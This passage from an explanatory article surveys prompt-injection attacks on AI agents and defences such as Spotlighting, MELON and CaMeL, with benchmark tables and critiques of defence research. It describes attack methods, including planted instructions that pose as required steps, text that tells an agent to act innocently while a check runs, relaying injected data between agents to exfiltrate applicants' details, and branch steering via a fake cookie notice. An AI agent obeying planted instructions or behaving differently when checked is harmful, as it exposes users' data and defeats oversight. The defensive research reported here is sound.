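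Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office work such as answering email or booking travel while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. It comes with a fixed set of attacks, so a defence can score well by stopping only those.

| Type of defence | Name | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
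|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% or 98%, depending on the method |
| Training | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

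Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against this defence or Spotlighting as little as 1 per cent of the time. The adaptive attacks often presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

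MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request can't be the cause, so MELON attributes the action to a planted instruction. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that tells the agent to behave innocently whenever it is summarising. The search program had no information about how MELON worked, but it still found texts that got past it 76 per cent of the time.

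The people in the contest beat every challenge. The search program was tried on a selection of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69 per cent of them. This shows that a defence can survive an automated test and still fail against human attackers. The comparison is between one program and the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better at this than the program.

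Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They gave the attacker a lot of computing power and, when testing detectors, let the attack program see the detector's confidence score. A stranger who emails a mail assistant gets no such feedback, although they may be able to practise on their own copy. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict how often real attackers will succeed. Most planted instructions seen on the public web so far are crude, and the researchers agree that detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attacks.

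The results are still a strong reason not to rely on any of these twelve defences alone to protect something valuable. The researchers recommend that developers spend time trying to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try. They also published their attack methods, arguing that people would otherwise deploy defences that only appear to work. Carlini had made much the same argument about Glaze.

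### Limiting the damage

If determined attackers can usually fool the model, the vendor can design the rest of the system so that a fooled model does little harm. In June 2025, eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations described several such designs, which Willison (2025) discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All of them prevent the agent from performing arbitrary tasks, so users trade some usefulness for security.

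The best-known design is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in the two and a half years before it appeared. CaMeL builds on his April 2023 idea of using two language models, one that plans and acts and one that reads untrusted text. He described the attack on the mail assistant that same month.

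Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the dentist's latest email and put the appointment in the calendar. The planning model sees this request but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the email, asks a second, quarantined model for the date and time, and creates a calendar entry. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. If the email contains an instruction to forward all the user's mail to a stranger, the quarantined model may well be fooled, but it can only return a wrong answer, such as a false date. The program has no step that forwards mail, and the email can't add one.

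Separating the models doesn't protect the information that passes through the program. If the user asks the assistant to send a report to an address given in an email, whoever wrote the email can choose the address. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each action, the system checks the labels against a security policy, and it can refuse to send a private report to someone who may not read it.

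The planning model has to write its program before it processes any data, which makes some tasks difficult or impossible. If the user says "do whatever my manager asks in her last email", the planner can't determine which steps to include, whereas an ordinary agent would read the email and then choose them.

#### Results from 2026

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL was far more secure on AgentDojo than Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. They then tested whether it still works when several agents cooperate. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, such as one for email and one for the calendar, and put another agent in charge. The table shows how often the benchmark's attacks succeeded, out of 949 attempts for each model and design.

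| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that still worked when each agent used CaMeL exploited the messages between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague. One agent fetched the details from a database where an attacker had planted an instruction. The agent in charge never read the instruction, but it pasted the summary containing it into a message to a third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

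Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data between agents separately. The receiving planner gets only the instructions, and the software blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. This works on the same principle as prepared statements, which keep a customer's search words out of an SQL command.

Putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL reduced the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Most of the failures happened because an agent committed to a plan before seeing the data.

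GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on these figures adding CaMeL would reduce the number of completed tasks without improving security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against that conclusion because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and adaptive attackers in a large contest succeeded against every leading model tested. The design of CaMeL also supports using it. Its planner never reads the untrusted text, so no wording of that text can influence the planner.

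That argument holds only if the software enforces the separation correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such designs, reports several flaws in CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that, in one of them, a value can keep its trusted label even though untrusted data determined it. For example, a program might set a marker to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email mentions an invoice. If the email doesn't, the marker stays at "no" and the software still treats it as trusted, although the email's author decided the outcome. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw because it uses CaMeL's software.

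Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect. The planner in this design can't see the screen, so its plans have to cover every window or notice that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that such plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. Their main result is that the design retains up to 57 per cent of an agent's performance when the agent gets five attempts at each of 109 tasks and a task counts as done if any attempt succeeds. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 31 of the 109 tasks, or 28 per cent.

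The attacker also keeps some influence. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and arrived at the attacker's website. The researchers call this *branch steering*, because the attacker adds nothing to the plan but chooses which of its branches the agent follows. CaMeL's policies help little, since a click can do anything from closing a window to deleting a file. Asking a second model to check the screen did not reliably stop the attack either.

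CaMeL also takes work to install. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a comparison of defences for AI agents, left it out of one benchmark because the researchers could not faithfully port its software and policies. A vendor would have to write policies for its own tools, and a mistake in one could make the attack possible again.

CaMeL was not among the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, although five of that paper's authors had helped to design it. One of the five, Ilia Shumailov, also co-wrote the studies of multiple agents and of computer use. These studies openly describe CaMeL's weaknesses, but a determined attack by people with no connection to it would be more convincing.

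### More papers on attacks than on defences

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that researchers get more credit for breaking AI systems than for protecting them. He sorted the papers cited in 16 systematic reviews of AI security and privacy by their main contribution. After removing duplicates, he counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The imbalance was greater at security conferences and journals (189 attack papers to 90 defence papers) than at AI ones (332 to 297).

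Zhang explains this mainly through incentives. An attack paper can succeed by showing that one version of one model fails under favourable conditions, while a defence paper has to show that a method works across many models and attacks without making the system much worse. Even then, somebody may break the defence the following year. Defences can also require new hardware or changes to a working product, which are hard for universities to make. Companies that make such changes often keep them private, so more defences may exist than the published record shows.

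One reply is that researchers have to map the threats before anyone can build good defences, and that a defence designed too early may be misleading. Zhang accepts this for new subjects but finds it less convincing for older ones such as adversarial examples and model extraction, where researchers have been describing attacks for years. He adds that if the need for mapping were temporary, the gap between the two counts should have narrowed as the field grew, but it widened, mainly from 2017 to 2022. This is weak evidence, because in a growing field the gap widens even if the ratio stays the same.

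Another reply is that defences already exist but are too hard to use. The image datasets fit this explanation well, since hashes were a standard remedy long before anyone showed that the datasets needed them. Zhang agrees that putting defences into practice may be the main obstacle in some areas, and wants researchers to get more credit for that work too.

Citation counts are weak evidence for any of these arguments, because they depend heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. Counting a paper once for each review that cites it gives 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Leaving out one review of attacks on image classifiers and similar models, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, reduces the ratio to 1.1. Leaving out one review of certified robustness instead, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, raises it to 1.9. Zhang acknowledges that his figures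 show how reviewers present the field and do not directly measure what it produces.

The labels are also debatable. Zhang counts techniques for defeating facial recognition as attacks, although people use them to protect their privacy. By that rule, Glaze would probably count as an attack on image generators. *The Attacker Moves Second* would also count as an attack paper, even though its purpose is to improve defences.

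The number of defence papers is also a poor measure of how well anyone is protected. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most of them from research papers that Zhang would count as defence papers. But the paper that led maintainers to add integrity checks to their image datasets would count as an attack paper.
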